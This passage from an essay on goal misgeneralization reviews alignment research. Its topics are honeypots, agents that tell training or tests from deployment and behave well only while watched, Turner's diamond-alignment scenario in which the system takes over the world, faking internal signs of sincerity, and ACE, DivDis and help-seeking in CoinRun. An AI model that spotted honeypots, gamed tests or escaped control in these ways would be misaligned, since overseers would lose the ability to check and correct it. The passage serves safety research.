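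Designers can instead stage a fake opportunity, called a honeypot, and penalize the agent for taking it. This could deter the agent, because it can't be sure that any opportunity is real. Suppose it gains 100 points from a real escape and loses 10 for falling for a honeypot. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a honeypot is above about 91% ($100/110$), the point where the expected gain and loss are equal. If it learns to recognize most honeypots, the remaining opportunities become attractive.

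Byrnes doubts that honeypots can also change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner who is caught and punished for several escape attempts but still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. Byrnes thinks an agent will keep separate concepts for breaking rules successfully and for getting caught. A honeypot would then teach it that a certain kind of opportunity leads to getting caught, so it would choose its opportunities more carefully rather than stop wanting to break rules. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check on an agent, but not as the main way to shape its goals.

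The prison example assumes part of the conclusion, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. A network whose goals are still forming may respond differently. The example fits better if the agent already has the unwanted goal and understands what its trainers are doing.

For an agent that can tell whether it is in training, being in training is itself a possible proxy. An agent with the goal "do the task while in training" earns full reward in every training case, and the designer can't vary this cue independently of the others, because every training case happens in training. The designer can vary only the signs of training, for example by giving some training tasks realistic files, real-looking users and ordinary delays, so that none of these marks a situation as deployment. But the agent can still recognize deployment from a single sign that the designer can't fake,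 such as a verifiable news event from after its training ended. Testing has the same weakness, because an agent that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends.

A CoinRun agent cannot learn this proxy, because nothing on its screen distinguishes training from anything else. The problem arises only once an agent knows enough to understand how developers train agents like it.

### Asking only for a strong target

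In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner tries to use the period before that. He describes how developers might train an AI system to value diamonds, which he chose because they are much simpler than human values. In his scenario, the system eventually takes over the world. Turner accepts this because he is only asking whether the system ends up making diamonds.

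The system first learns to predict a large amount of data and to imitate people, which should give it a concept of a diamond. The developers then reward it for approaching diamonds. To keep it from learning to like gems or shiny objects, they replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalize it for approaching those. This is ordinary decorrelation, but Turner adds that the developers could examine which internal features a diamond activates and choose cases in which only the diamond feature separates what the system should approach from what it should avoid.

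He requires less of the trained system than other designers do, since it may also learn to value games, power, human approval and the reward itself, as long as it strongly values diamonds. In his account, occasional mistakes in the reward do little harm because each one only slightly strengthens some other habit. Because the system is trained before it understands that it is in training, it can't yet behave well just to protect some other goal. Later, when it can foresee how further training would change it, a system that mainly values diamonds will avoid changes that would lead to fewer of them.

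Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot, while tasks hard enough to require thinking would also reward many goals unrelated to diamonds. He expected the system to value glittering things or being near diamonds, and he thought nobody could predict which motives would prevail once it began to reflect on them.

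Turner asked why the system would value these things instead of diamonds rather than in addition to them. He agreed that the attachment to diamonds might not form properly, but considered this a research question that simple changes to the training might solve. He argued that if the attachment is strong when the system starts to reorganize its values, it will weigh against any plan that leads to no diamonds. Another commenter thought that motives connected with planning and gaining power would have an advantage at that stage, because they would drive the reflection. On this view, the attachment to diamonds might be more like an urge to eat ice cream, which a person can have without thinking that ice cream matters morally.

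Small agents provide some evidence on the weaker requirement. Mini and colleagues' maze agent supports Turner's view that a learner can pick up several goals at once, but in some mazes it still chose the corner over the cheese. Having the target among an agent's goals isn't enough if a stronger goal conflicts with it. The outcome depends on how strong the target is, and Turner offers no way to measure that in advance.

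His proposal also depends on early lessons lasting. A commenter on the original post questioned whether they would in very large networks, where each update changes the network only slightly and the order of training may matter less. The order had a small effect on Brown and Young's maze agents, but that is weak evidence about a system that can reason about its own training.

Varied environments could supply Turner's sapphires and chairs, but they couldn't ensure that the network already has the right concept, that this concept gets most of the credit, or that it keeps its influence as the system becomes more capable. Turner lists versions of all three as open questions. He expects interpretability research to help most with the first two, since both concern early training, when a network is easier to check.

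### Rewards that read the agent's representations

If two motives produce the same behavior, the reward could instead depend on what goes on inside the agent. The theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cover only feedback on behavior, so they don't rule this out, and the paper suggests training with interpretability methods as future work.

Byrnes thinks the brain already does something like this. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines that the brain's reward system can detect a spider only when it is visible. A person who closed their eyes would stop receiving the negative signal and would eventually learn that a nearby spider is fine as long as it stays out of sight. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor feeds into the reward system and responds to the thought of a spider as well as the sight of one. The negative signal therefore continues while the person's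 eyes are closed, and they keep treating the spider as bad.

An overseer who can't see a violation is in the same position as the person with closed eyes. A predictor that responded to the agent's representation of the violation could still penalize it. No change to the environment can do this, because the necessary information is in the network.

But the predictor would have to be right in the cases that matter, and developers would have to check it in cases where they know what the agent represents. It could also become a proxy. A commenter on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* objected that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" would now include faking the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. His argument also applies to some rewards that depend on internal states, such as rewards for curiosity, and he had not yet worked out which ones it doesn't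 apply to.

An alternative is to stop adjusting the agent's motives before they fit the reward too closely. According to Byrnes, training for too long teaches the agent to exploit every error in the reward, while stopping too early leaves goals that the reward would have corrected. Adding distinguishing cases is meant to make the agent's goals fit the reward better, which helps only as far as the reward is right. Byrnes offers no general solution to this conflict, and he thinks halting all learning of motives at a fixed time would be too crude.

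### Learning two goals and choosing one

Armstrong and colleagues let the agent keep more than one explanation of its reward. After the usual training in *CoinRun*, the agent explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right. It received no reward and recorded images of its first 50 steps in each level. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

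The experimenters built two agents from these candidates. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of both rewards. For the other, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin, which is a single bit of information. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. The last column of the table again assumes that the best possible agent could get the coin in 95% of levels:

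| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Share of possible improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.1% | 9% |
| Prudent | 65.4% | 25% |
| Coin reward chosen by a person | 71.7% | 41% |

The agent with the chosen reward turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, so its goal seems to have changed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved goal misgeneralization is too strong. The agent with the chosen reward also had extra practice on the new levels, which the standard agent did not. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same practice with only the reward for going right. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE finds its candidates, so other researchers can't easily check whether it would work elsewhere.

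DivDis, a published method for classifiers, suggests how such a search can work. It trains one network with several outputs, all of which must fit the labeled data, and penalizes statistical dependence between their predictions on unlabeled cases. The outputs therefore learn different rules that fit the labels equally well.

Both methods need cases in which the candidate goals diverge, but they don't need the correct reward for those cases. They are therefore useful when such cases are easy to collect and hard to score. ACE was given levels with coins in the middle before it had to separate coins from walls, and it might not have found the right candidate if every coin had still been at the end. The final choice also requires someone who can tell the candidates apart. A person can easily distinguish a coin from a wall, but a picture of a finished repair and a picture of a convincing fake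 may look identical, in which case asking the overseer to choose between them would reward the proxy again.

### Asking for help

An agent could also stop in an unfamiliar situation and let a supervisor take over. Trinh and colleagues compared several ways for a CoinRun agent to decide when to ask for help, and asking consistently improved its performance. The agent still asked too late when the method relied on its internal state, because the internal state of a network that doesn't represent the coin doesn't indicate that the coin is in an unusual place.

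To ask for help, the agent therefore needs a warning signal that responds to the target, even though training gave it no reason to notice the target. Trinh and colleagues recommend designing the request strategy for the particular training algorithm, and they warn against networks that ignore information that isn't immediately relevant to reward. Varying the coin's position during training would make the coin relevant, but then the agent would probably need less help with coins. A late request does little harm in a game, where the agent can walk back, but it would be useless after an irreversible action.

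A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a related precaution for rewards. Before choosing a plan, the agent would estimate the uncertainty in each predicted reward and subtract several times that uncertainty from the prediction. If it subtracted five times the uncertainty, a strange plan with a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 2 would score −2, while a familiar plan with a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 would score 2.5. The agent would choose the familiar plan or look for a safe way to learn more about the strange one.

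Both precautions depend on the agent being uncertain when it should be. If an overseer has confidently approved hundreds of fake repairs, the agent has no reason to doubt the next one, and a supervisor who also mistakes fake repairs for real ones would tell it to go ahead.
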